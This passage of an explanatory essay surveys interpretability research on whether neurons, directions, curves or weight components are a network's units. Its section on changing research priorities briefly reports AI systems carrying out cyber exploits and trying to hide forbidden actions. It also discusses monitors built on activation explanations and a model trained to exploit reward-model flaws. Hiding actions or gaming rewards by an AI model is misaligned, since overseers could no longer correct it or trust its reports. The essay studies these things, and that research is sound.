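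This argument shows that the axes matter to the computation, but not that the value along any of them has a meaning one could state briefly. It is also weaker for some inputs. The point (2, 1), for example, has two positive coordinates both before and after the rotation, so ReLU doesn't change it in either case. The next layer may also use neurons in combination, as in Geiger and colleagues' small network, where two neurons affected later computation only through their sum.

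### Concept cells

Each nerve cell also combines many inputs and then either fires or does not, so a looser version of the argument applies to brains. The best-known biological example is the *concept cell* of the human medial temporal lobe. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to find the source of their seizures. One cell fired for many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for other people, animals or buildings. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, for a drawing of her and for her written name.

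These cells look quite unlike the mixed cells of frontal cortex, but the patients saw only about a hundred pictures in a session and could recognise many thousands of things. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) estimated from similar recordings that a typical cell in the region responds to dozens of different things. Some of these are related, though. The Aniston cell also fired for Lisa Kudrow, who appeared in the same television series. The recordings also don't show whether the brain uses these cells' activity, because nobody changed a cell's activity to see whether the patient would then think of someone else.

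### What a gated neuron reads and writes

Many current language models use a more complicated neuron than the ReLU kind, known as a SwiGLU or gated neuron. It has two vectors of incoming weights, g and u, and one vector of outgoing weights, w. For an incoming activation h, its own activation is

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the neuron adds a·w to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU: close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. The first dot product therefore works as a gate on the second.

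| Gate, g·h | Second input, u·h | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | 5.7w |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | −5.7w |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | −0.28w |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | 0.28w |

Whatever the input, the neuron writes along the line through w. It can write strongly in either direction along that line when the gate is open, and it still writes a little when the gate is nearly shut. Researchers call the two directions the neuron's *poles*.

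A gated neuron reads from the residual stream along two directions and writes to it along a third. Even if neurons are the units of the MLP, describing their inputs and outputs still requires directions. The disagreement is over which directions count, and on the neuron view they are the ones given by each neuron's weights.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Researchers moved away from neurons because so many looked *polysemantic*, meaning that they responded to apparently unrelated things. The most famous was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described a circuit from the same model in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons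 could recover it, and they used this example to introduce superposition.

One of them, Cammarata, has since changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he published in October 2026 at the interpretability company Goodfire, he argues that the two cases were errors. His main point about the car circuit is that no later neuron reads the supposed combination. If so, an observer could decode "car" from the dog neurons, but the network never does. He adds that he never saw another circuit of its kind and knows of no other published example.

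Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report in the Chinese technology press, describes Cammarata's alternative. His team traced gradients and ablated parts of the circuit, and found that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and has two matching sides. The signal then goes to separate circuits for cars and for dogs. The neurons got their earlier label because the images researchers had synthesised to excite them as much as possible looked like dogs, a result of InceptionV1's training set containing far more dogs than cars. The cat-and-car neuron responds to V shapes, including foxes' pointed faces, flames, and the jets of water from a fireboat, while round shapes push its activation the other way.

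"V shape" is a better hypothesis than "cats and cars", even if it sounds contrived, because it predicts responses to things that were not on the original list, such as flames.

Cammarata also retrained the model. He and others had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. He kept the training data and model size the same but added architectural improvements that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn, and he found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several.

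Leiphone describes a harsher test in which researchers cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features together, this network should have done so. Instead, one neuron for "curves and rings" replaced ten that had each detected curves at a different angle, and two others detected circles.

This is good evidence that networks can save capacity by generalising. But curves and circles may not be the best place to look for superposition, which is only supposed to help when features are sparse, because they appear in many photographs. Superposition is much more useful in a language model for features such as a particular bridge and a particular chemical reaction, because hardly any text mentions both.

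### Counting a neuron's jobs

Early attempts to interpret individual neurons in language models mostly failed. Bricken and colleagues (2023), at Anthropic, rated neurons in a one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project started by Cammarata found that same year that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

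Cammarata now reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent cannot be attributed to any one of them. The 90 per cent figure also depends on counting poles separately, since a neuron with one job at its positive pole and an unrelated job at its negative pole counts as two poles with one job each.

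Whether a neuron appears to do one job depends heavily on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which his tool missed because it considered only the preceding text. For strong activations alone, he estimates that closer to 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, but his samples were fairly small and he warns against relying too heavily on any such score.

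He attributes most of the remaining mess to *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron acquires new triggers during training, each related to an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Leiphone gives a longer chain, in which a neuron for rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, then round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli.

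People can connect almost any two things with enough links, so a plausible chain is weak evidence when someone constructs it after the fact. A fair control would mix the top examples of two different neurons and measure how often people still find a story that connects them. Watching the triggers appear in order during training, as Cammarata does, is much more convincing.

Even if a neuron that responded to rapeseed came to respond to broccoli too for a sensible reason, later layers receive only its activation, which is a single number. If that number is the same for both plants, a later neuron whose output should depend on which one is present must receive that information from elsewhere in the network.

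### Removing the weak activations

One could reasonably ignore the extra meanings that weak activations bring if those activations did little. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion to Cammarata's essay, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. In each layer of such a model, a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few small MLPs, called experts, out of a larger set. For every token and layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

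The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. If the loss was originally 2, a 2.9 per cent rise would add 0.058. That increase could come from the probability of the right token falling by about 6 per cent everywhere, or from the right token becoming 330 times less likely in one prediction in 100 while the rest stay the same. A small rise in the average loss over ordinary text therefore doesn't rule out that weak activations matter a great deal in rare cases.

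inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, raised a more specific problem. The model also has a *shared expert*, an MLP that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. Counting it, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8. If one ranks all the neurons together, the model needs 12 per cent of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

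The pseudonymous researchers behind that post then repeated the measurement on 23 open models, always allowing a rise of 2.9 per cent. Within each family of dense models (those without separate experts), the share of neurons that a model needs goes down as the model gets bigger. In Gemma 3, from Google, it falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The number of neurons needed goes up all the same:

| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
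|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

To explain one word, 286,000 neurons are too many for a person to examine. This is a serious problem for understanding large models neuron by neuron, but it does not count against neurons as units of computation, since a program can have any number of variables. Narrower tasks may need far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful to the model's behaviour.

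In the post, the researchers also tested how much of the apparent selectivity comes from the neurons themselves. In two mixture-of-experts models, the experts' neurons looked unusually selective only on tokens that the router had sent them. When the researchers grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in these two models therefore comes from sorting the tokens first. The researchers have not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

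### Roles in a circuit, and random directions

Tigges and colleagues judge a neuron mainly by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, rather than by the texts that activate it. They then cluster these small circuits into what they call *modes*. Most neurons have a single mode, or one whose causal effect far outweighs the rest. One neuron, for example, is mostly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and examine in two case studies how the surrounding circuit resolves the ambiguity.

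This is the right kind of measure for deciding what the units are, because it depends on what later operations do. But one can trace the causes and effects of any direction in the space of neuron activations, so finding them for individual neurons proves little by itself. The study therefore includes random directions as baselines. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) had earlier compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons in image classifiers with those that most strongly activated random directions, and found the two sets about equally easy to interpret.

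A random direction in a layer with thousands of neurons gives a small weight to nearly all of them. If each neuron has a few clear roles, a random direction should mix many roles together. It should also rarely take extreme values, because so many small contributions average out. If neurons did no better than random directions on these measures, most of the case for treating them as units would be gone. Even if they did better, a carefully chosen direction, such as a combination of five neurons, might do better still.

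One way to look for such combinations is to train a *transcoder*, a second network that learns to reproduce what an MLP block does using a much wider hidden layer in which few units are active at once. The directions it learns need not match the original neurons, yet *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many of its features are "neurons in disguise". Other features may not be, but a transcoder would be unlikely to recover so many neurons unless they were already good units.

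### Predicting a neuron from a description

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each, then tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages in which the neuron fired from random text, and was right 95 per cent of the time.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron was strongly active. These simulated values undid 73 per cent of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that it was possible to undo.
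- Agents used the description to write passages that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy. If a neuron responds to wedding vows, a judge who knows only that it relates to weddings can usually tell the passages that activate it from random text. A harder version would use near misses instead of random text. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which treats interpreting neurons as a measurement problem, includes such a control in its study of programming concepts. Besides examples of the concept, it uses a fixed set of inputs in which the relevant token appears in a different role and a fixed set of ordinary code. This distinguishes a neuron that responds to the word "for" wherever it occurs from one that responds to for loops.

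The simulation is more demanding because it scores the description by its effect on the model, but it applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The descriptions are least precise in the middle range, where most activations fall.

All of this depends on the texts that the researchers chose. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the value of interpretability lies in predicting what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and proposes using harder material, including patterns the model must learn within the prompt, nonsense strings, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to break a model's safeguards (jailbreaks). The synthetic passages partly meet this objection because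 they test the neuron on text beyond anything in the corpus. But they are based on the existing description of the neuron, so they would miss a second function that appears only in jailbreaks.

### What neurons contribute to the output

A neuron that looks polysemantic from its inputs may have quite a simple output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of its activating texts does not mention their shared name. But in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. It does this only through negative activations, so it adds −w.

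Shone and Dunlap, whose work is part of a research programme at Anthropic, found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that writes one concept with a vector w and another with −w does not count, because it writes them at different times. Part of this result follows from the design of the MLP, since a neuron can only write along one line, but it is an empirical finding that the vector on that line so rarely stands for two unrelated concepts.

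They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This answers a common objection to treating neurons as the units, which is that each layer might have its own code. The result supports directions equally well, because it suggests that a direction in the residual stream can mean much the same thing wherever a later layer reads it.

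Facts are more spread out, so making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, but no single neuron is the unit for "the capital of Texas is Austin", even if each one has a clear meaning. Using combinations of neurons lets a network store a very large number of facts, since there are about 166 million ways to choose three neurons from a thousand.

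In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons with trained classifiers and steering methods. They used either an AI agent or a simple similarity search to pick neurons based on the passages that activated them most strongly, their descriptions and the apparent meaning of their outputs. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors worked about as well for steering as trained methods.

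Sakata and colleagues' comparison of classifiers with the model's own computation suggests that coordinates the model ignores can help a classifier to detect harm, but not to steer the model. A neuron's output vector, by contrast, is a direction the model itself writes along.

Steering a model with a neuron's output vector is not strong evidence on its own, however, because such pushes easily change what a model does. The anonymous *Neuron Persona Library* (2026) added the output vector of each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B to the residual stream, once with a positive sign and once with a negative one, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, just under 4 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, including a smallpox virus. The pushes started at 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream vector, so they are a poor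 guide to what one neuron does in normal operation. There was also no comparison with the same number of pushes along random vectors, so the count cannot show that neurons' vectors are special.

### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

The case for neurons does not extend to the residual stream. In the same model, Qwen3-8B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions, so there are 108 neuron output vectors for every dimension. If most of these vectors have distinct meanings, the stream has to represent those meanings in superposition.

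Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, at least in well-trained networks that are close to full capacity. (Networks with spare capacity don't need to compress anything.) She argues that the need for compression is much greater in the stream, and that superposition in both places would create too much interference. She thinks a mechanism for correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worth it. She also cites VPD, a method from Goodfire that splits a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons.

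The last point is the only direct measurement among her reasons, but a decomposition that missed rare components would produce the same result. The argument from interference is more general but depends on how much noise a network can tolerate. Garg and colleagues' bounds show that reading features linearly becomes much harder as more of them are active at once, so the strength of this argument may differ between layers and between kinds of text.

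Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues concentrate on neurons and say much less about the residual stream, or about attention, which has no neurons of this kind. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, but predicts that the residual stream will require a method that finds multidimensional subspaces and that attention will require a decomposition of the weights.

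## The case for curves, subspaces and weight components

Some variables are hard to represent as a single number. The day of the week is one example, because Sunday has to be next to both Saturday and Monday. Yet defenders of directions and defenders of neurons both tend to assume that a network stores each variable as a single number, either a dot product or a neuron's activation.

### Days of the week on a circle

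Suppose that a network places the seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius one. Monday is at 0 degrees, and each later day is another 51.4 degrees (a seventh of a full turn) further round. Two coordinates locate a day in the plane of the circle:

| Day | Angle in degrees | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
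| Thursday | 154.3 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.7 | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.1 | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6 | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The cosine is the value along the direction that points at Monday. It is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so a later layer that read only this number could not tell them apart.

Tilting the direction ten degrees towards Tuesday gives each day a different reading, but no fixed step along the direction corresponds to "one day later". From highest to lowest, the order is Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Moving one day later lowers the reading by 0.24 from Monday to Tuesday and by 0.80 from Tuesday to Wednesday, but raises it by 0.57 from Friday to Saturday.

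In the plane, by contrast, "one day later" is always the same rotation, by α = 51.4 degrees:

$$x' = x\cos\alpha - y\sin\alpha,\qquad y' = x\sin\alpha + y\cos\alpha.$$

Each new coordinate depends on both of the old ones, so for this operation the variable is the pair.

Engels and colleagues (2025) found circles like this in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They grouped similar directions learned by sparse autoencoders, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. The groups for days of the week and months of the year formed circles.

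To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. GPT-2 small got most of these wrong, so the evidence shows only that information can be read from its circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did well enough to test. When the researchers moved the activation to a different day's place on the circle, the answers changed to match, and in early layers this worked nearly as well as replacing the whole activation. This is good evidence that these two models use the circles. The intervention also changes both coordinates together, as it should if the pair represents a single variable.

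Any two directions span a plane, so Engels and colleagues count a feature as multidimensional only if no change of coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. On the circle, a cosine of 0.62 leaves only two possible sines, so the coordinates are not independent. This criterion rules out many arbitrary pairings, but it concerns only how activations are distributed. Showing whether later layers treat the pair as one variable requires an intervention.

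### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a more elaborate code in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They applied Fourier analysis, which finds repeating patterns, to the models' activations for whole numbers. The strongest patterns repeated every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Combined with a component that simply grows with the number, they form a generalised helix:

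$$h(a)\approx C\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\,\big],$$

where a is the number and C is a fitted matrix that places the curve in activation space.

Each circle handles part of an addition. On the circle of period 10, every unit is 36 degrees, so 37, whose last digit is 7, is at 252 degrees and 25 is at 180. The angles add up to 432 degrees, which is the same as 72, the angle for a last digit of 2. On the circle of period 100, 37 is at 133.2 degrees and 25 is at 90, and these add up to the angle for 62.

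The researchers confirmed that the models use the helix by replacing the activation for one number with the fitted helix's value for another. This changed the answers almost as effectively as inserting the second number's real activation, and more effectively than using the other curves they fitted.

To add two angles, though, a network has to multiply coordinates:

$$\cos(A+B)=\cos A\cos B-\sin A\sin B.$$

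Kantamneni and Tegmark traced most of this step to the MLP blocks but could not determine how the neurons carry it out. So the helix may be the right description of what the residual stream stores, even if neurons are the right units for the step that transforms it. Lee and colleagues list a similar spiral for the periodic table in LLaMA3 70B.

### What these cases refute

One could reply that the circle is still linear in an important sense, because two linear probes recover the cosine and sine of its angle. Lee and colleagues' formation claim allows for this, since its W is a matrix that can return several numbers. Olah (2024) argued that a representation is linear if concepts combine by addition and a concept's strength scales its vector, and neither condition limits a concept to one dimension. Engels and colleagues seem to have accepted the point, since they changed their paper's title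 from *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

Later layers can also pick out a single day on the circle with a dot product. The dot product with the vector for Wednesday is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and lower for the other days, so a neuron with a threshold of 0.9 would fire only for Wednesday. If the days were on a straight line, no single threshold could isolate a day in the middle, because a dot product is always highest at one end. A curve may therefore be useful even for variables that aren't cyclic. Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text along a curve in a low-dimensional subspace.

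So the circle and the helix refute the strong hypothesis if it means that every feature is a single direction. They don't refute the claim that every feature lies in a linear subspace, and they aren't evidence against the weak hypothesis.

Gated recurrent networks, an older kind of network that processes a sequence one token at a time, provide a harder case. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained them to memorise a sequence and repeat it. In the larger networks, each position had its own linear subspace. The smallest networks stored tokens from different positions in the same directions but at different magnitudes, nested like the layers of an onion.

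A simplified version has two symbols, s₁ and s₂, each either +1 or −1, and one stored number:

$$h = s_1 + 0.4\,s_2.$$

The sign of h gives the first symbol, s₁. The second symbol is +1 when h is 1.4 or −0.6 and −1 when h is 0.6 or −1.4, so no single threshold on h can recover it. Recovering it requires first working out s₁ and subtracting it from h.

Csordás and colleagues tested this by learning a vector for each token and a scaling factor for each position, then using them to swap tokens in the stored state. In the smallest networks, these swaps usually had the intended effect, while interventions that assumed a separate subspace for each position failed. So steering can work without linear reading. In the simplified version, for example, adding 0.8 changes the second symbol from −1 to +1 whatever the first one is.

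This refutes the claim that every feature lies in its own linear subspace, but the evidence comes from tiny networks on a copying task, and larger networks on the same task used linear codes. One could restore a general rule by allowing any function as a readout, but Geiger and colleagues warn that looser mappings may permit too many claims about what a system represents.

### Splitting the weights

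Directions, neurons and curves all describe activations. What a layer does with an activation depends on its weights, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for the units there. Their method is VPD, which Linsefors, one of the co-authors, cited in her argument about superposition. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

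Each piece, or *subcomponent*, takes the dot product of the incoming activation with v_c and outputs u_c scaled by the result. If the dot product is zero, the subcomponent does nothing on that input. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A subcomponent therefore consists of two directions from the network's weights, one for reading and one for writing. This would resolve the two-number example, in which the activation was (3c, c) and the next layer read only the second number. Every row of that layer's weight matrix is a multiple of (0, 1), so one subcomponent that reads along (0, 1) is enough to rebuild the matrix.

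The weights alone usually don't determine the split. Suppose a layer copies two numbers. We can split its matrix into one piece that copies the first number and one that copies the second, or into two pieces that read and write along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both pairs add up to the same matrix. If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs only one piece to process each input, while the second needs both. If the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the reverse is true.

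Bushnaq and colleagues use this kind of economy to choose among splits. They train the pieces to meet four conditions:

- together they add up to the original weights;
- as few as possible matter for any one input;
- on a given input, the network's output survives the removal of any combination of pieces that don't matter for it;
- each piece is as simple as possible.

Because of the second condition, the units depend partly on the texts the researchers use. The method also assumes that the network doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues say that without this kind of modularity, no method could separate a network into functional parts.

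### Ablation by an adversary

The third condition is the most demanding. VPD estimates an importance g between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input, and then keeps a fraction

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

of the piece, where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays whole, while a piece with g = 0 can be kept, removed or weakened by any amount. An earlier version of the method drew r at random. VPD searches for the values of r that damage the output most.

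The search matters because errors can cancel out. If 1,000 supposedly unimportant pieces each add 1 to an output or subtract 1 from it, in equal numbers, removing all of them changes nothing. Keeping a random fraction of each piece typically changes the output by only about 9, but removing only the pieces that add changes it by 500. Pieces that pass the adversary's test are therefore much safer to leave out of an explanation. *Linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, which introduces the paper, says that adversarial ablation seemed important for finding the pieces that actually caused an output, and that this casts some doubt on subnetworks found without it.

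The adversary can also push the network into states that no real text would produce, and a piece might seem important only because of how the network behaves in those states. The test is therefore more likely to keep an unnecessary piece than to discard a necessary one.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. With the same number of active pieces, VPD usually reproduced the model's behaviour better than transcoders did, and its pieces were about as easy to interpret. VPD also avoided much of the *feature splitting* that affects transcoders, in which one concept breaks into several narrower ones.

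The results for attention are perhaps the most interesting, because attention layers have no neurons like those in an MLP. A transformer divides each attention layer into parallel parts called heads, but many of the subcomponents span several heads. One subcomponent responds to certain forms of the verb "to be". Together with another, it detects "it" followed by one of those forms, which helps distinguish different uses of phrases like "it is". If a function is spread over several heads, a researcher who studies one head at a time will see only part of it.

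The researchers also edited weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a small hackathon project, retrained parts of the same model that related to German. Performance improved as soon as the project switched to the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. Edits with predictable effects are good evidence that the subcomponents do something specific, but this is one case, and the natural comparison is with a random subcomponent of the same size.

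A subcomponent may still be too small to be the whole unit. Rotating a day round the circle takes at least two subcomponents, and any two perpendicular reading directions in the plane work equally well. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to cluster subcomponents into larger components, but they rarely needed it to interpret the subcomponents they examined. It is not yet known whether the method works on models thousands of times larger. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that calling the pieces a network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

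### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) have tried to explain activations without a fixed list of units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they train two copies of a language model as a pair. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a few paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* receives only this text and produces an activation, and training rewards the pair for how closely this activation matches the original.

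They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where h is the activation, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the typical error is still about 55 per cent of the typical distance between an activation and the average.

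A high score also doesn't guarantee that the text captures what later layers use. In the two-number example, suppose c is equally often 0 and 1. A reconstruction that gets the first number exactly right and always gives the average for the second scores 0.9, but it loses everything the next layer uses.

Successful reconstruction also doesn't show that the text is true. The verbaliser could learn to write "cheese" whenever an activation concerns France, and the reconstructor could learn to decode it. To prevent such private codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They later found that paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French did little harm to reconstruction. This is good evidence that reconstruction depends on the text's meaning rather than its exact wording.

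The meaning can still be false, since a paraphrase of a false statement is also false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this with Qwen2.5-7B by replacing the initial summaries with implausible statements. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as one with a normal start, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. Starting from sensible summaries may make the statements much more truthful, but the reconstruction score can't establish that.

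Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false details in their own explanations too. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's explanation included a specific source that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable. Removing true claims damaged reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any single claim was true.

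Interventions provide better evidence that an explanation captures something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the verbaliser's text for the end of the first line suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then wrote a line that fitted the edited plan.

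In another experiment, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number and hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often. A random vector had less effect, so the result is harder to dismiss as a general effect of disturbing the activation.

Both experiments use directions, because the difference between two reconstructions is a vector, but the method doesn't need a fixed list of them. This can be an advantage when such a list would be incomplete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a model trained to exploit supposed flaws in *reward models*, the systems that score answers during training. A sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that linked them. The language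 autoencoder's text sometimes included that idea explicitly. However, the language autoencoder started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its text may have reflected what that model had learned about the flaws as well as the content of the activation.

Written explanations of an activation give researchers hypotheses about what it contains, and sometimes a vector to test them with. They don't show which weights use that information or what those weights do with it. The explanations are not units of computation, because no later layer takes them as input.

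### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain networks completely by breaking them down into interpretable components. In December 2026 the team announced that this was no longer its main focus and that it now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team, which includes Smith, had described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

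Most of Lindsey's reasons are about urgency. AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

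These would be good reasons to change course even if every network had a perfect decomposition. The reason more relevant to units is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A monitor can be useful if it detects information that merely accompanies bad behaviour, so its success would support the formation claim without settling the use claim.

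## Whether decoding a concept shows that it is represented

Researchers who claim that a brain or a neural network represents a concept usually start with a decoder that predicts the concept from activity. A decoder can succeed for other reasons, which one has to consider before accepting the claim. Researchers have devised several tests that each rule out some of these reasons.

### Training and testing a decoder

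A typical example is *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, a study of primate prefrontal cortex. The researchers chose labels for each trial, such as the number of dots the animal saw first (1, 3 or 9), the rule it had to follow and the action it took, then collected the firing rates of 537 cells in 50-millisecond windows. Because they had recorded the cells in separate sessions, they combined trials with the same label into a *pseudo-population*, as if they had recorded all the cells at the same time. This common shortcut loses any noise that cells share on a single trial.

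Next, they trained a linear decoder, in this case a support vector machine. With two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1, a standard version chooses weights w and an offset b to minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;1-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)\big)+\lambda\|w\|^2,$$

where hᵢ is the activity on trial i. The sum penalises trials that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The last term, called *regularisation*, penalises large weights, which makes the decoder less sensitive to accidents of particular trials. For three or more labels, researchers combine several decoders of this kind.

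A decoder's accuracy on its training trials is very little evidence that it has found a real pattern. Each decoder in this study learned from 10 trials per label, so with three labels it had 30 points in a 537-dimensional space. Unless the points are specially arranged, a flat boundary in d dimensions can divide up to d + 1 of them into any two groups, so the decoder could have fit random labels perfectly. The researchers therefore tested each decoder on 10 other trials per label and averaged the results over 20 random draws.

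Finally, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with shuffled labels to estimate the accuracy expected by chance. They accepted a result only if chance would produce one as good less than 1 per cent of the time. Shuffling does not protect against confounds. If the displays with nine dots were also the brightest, a decoder that relied entirely on brightness would still beat the shuffled versions, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and brightness.

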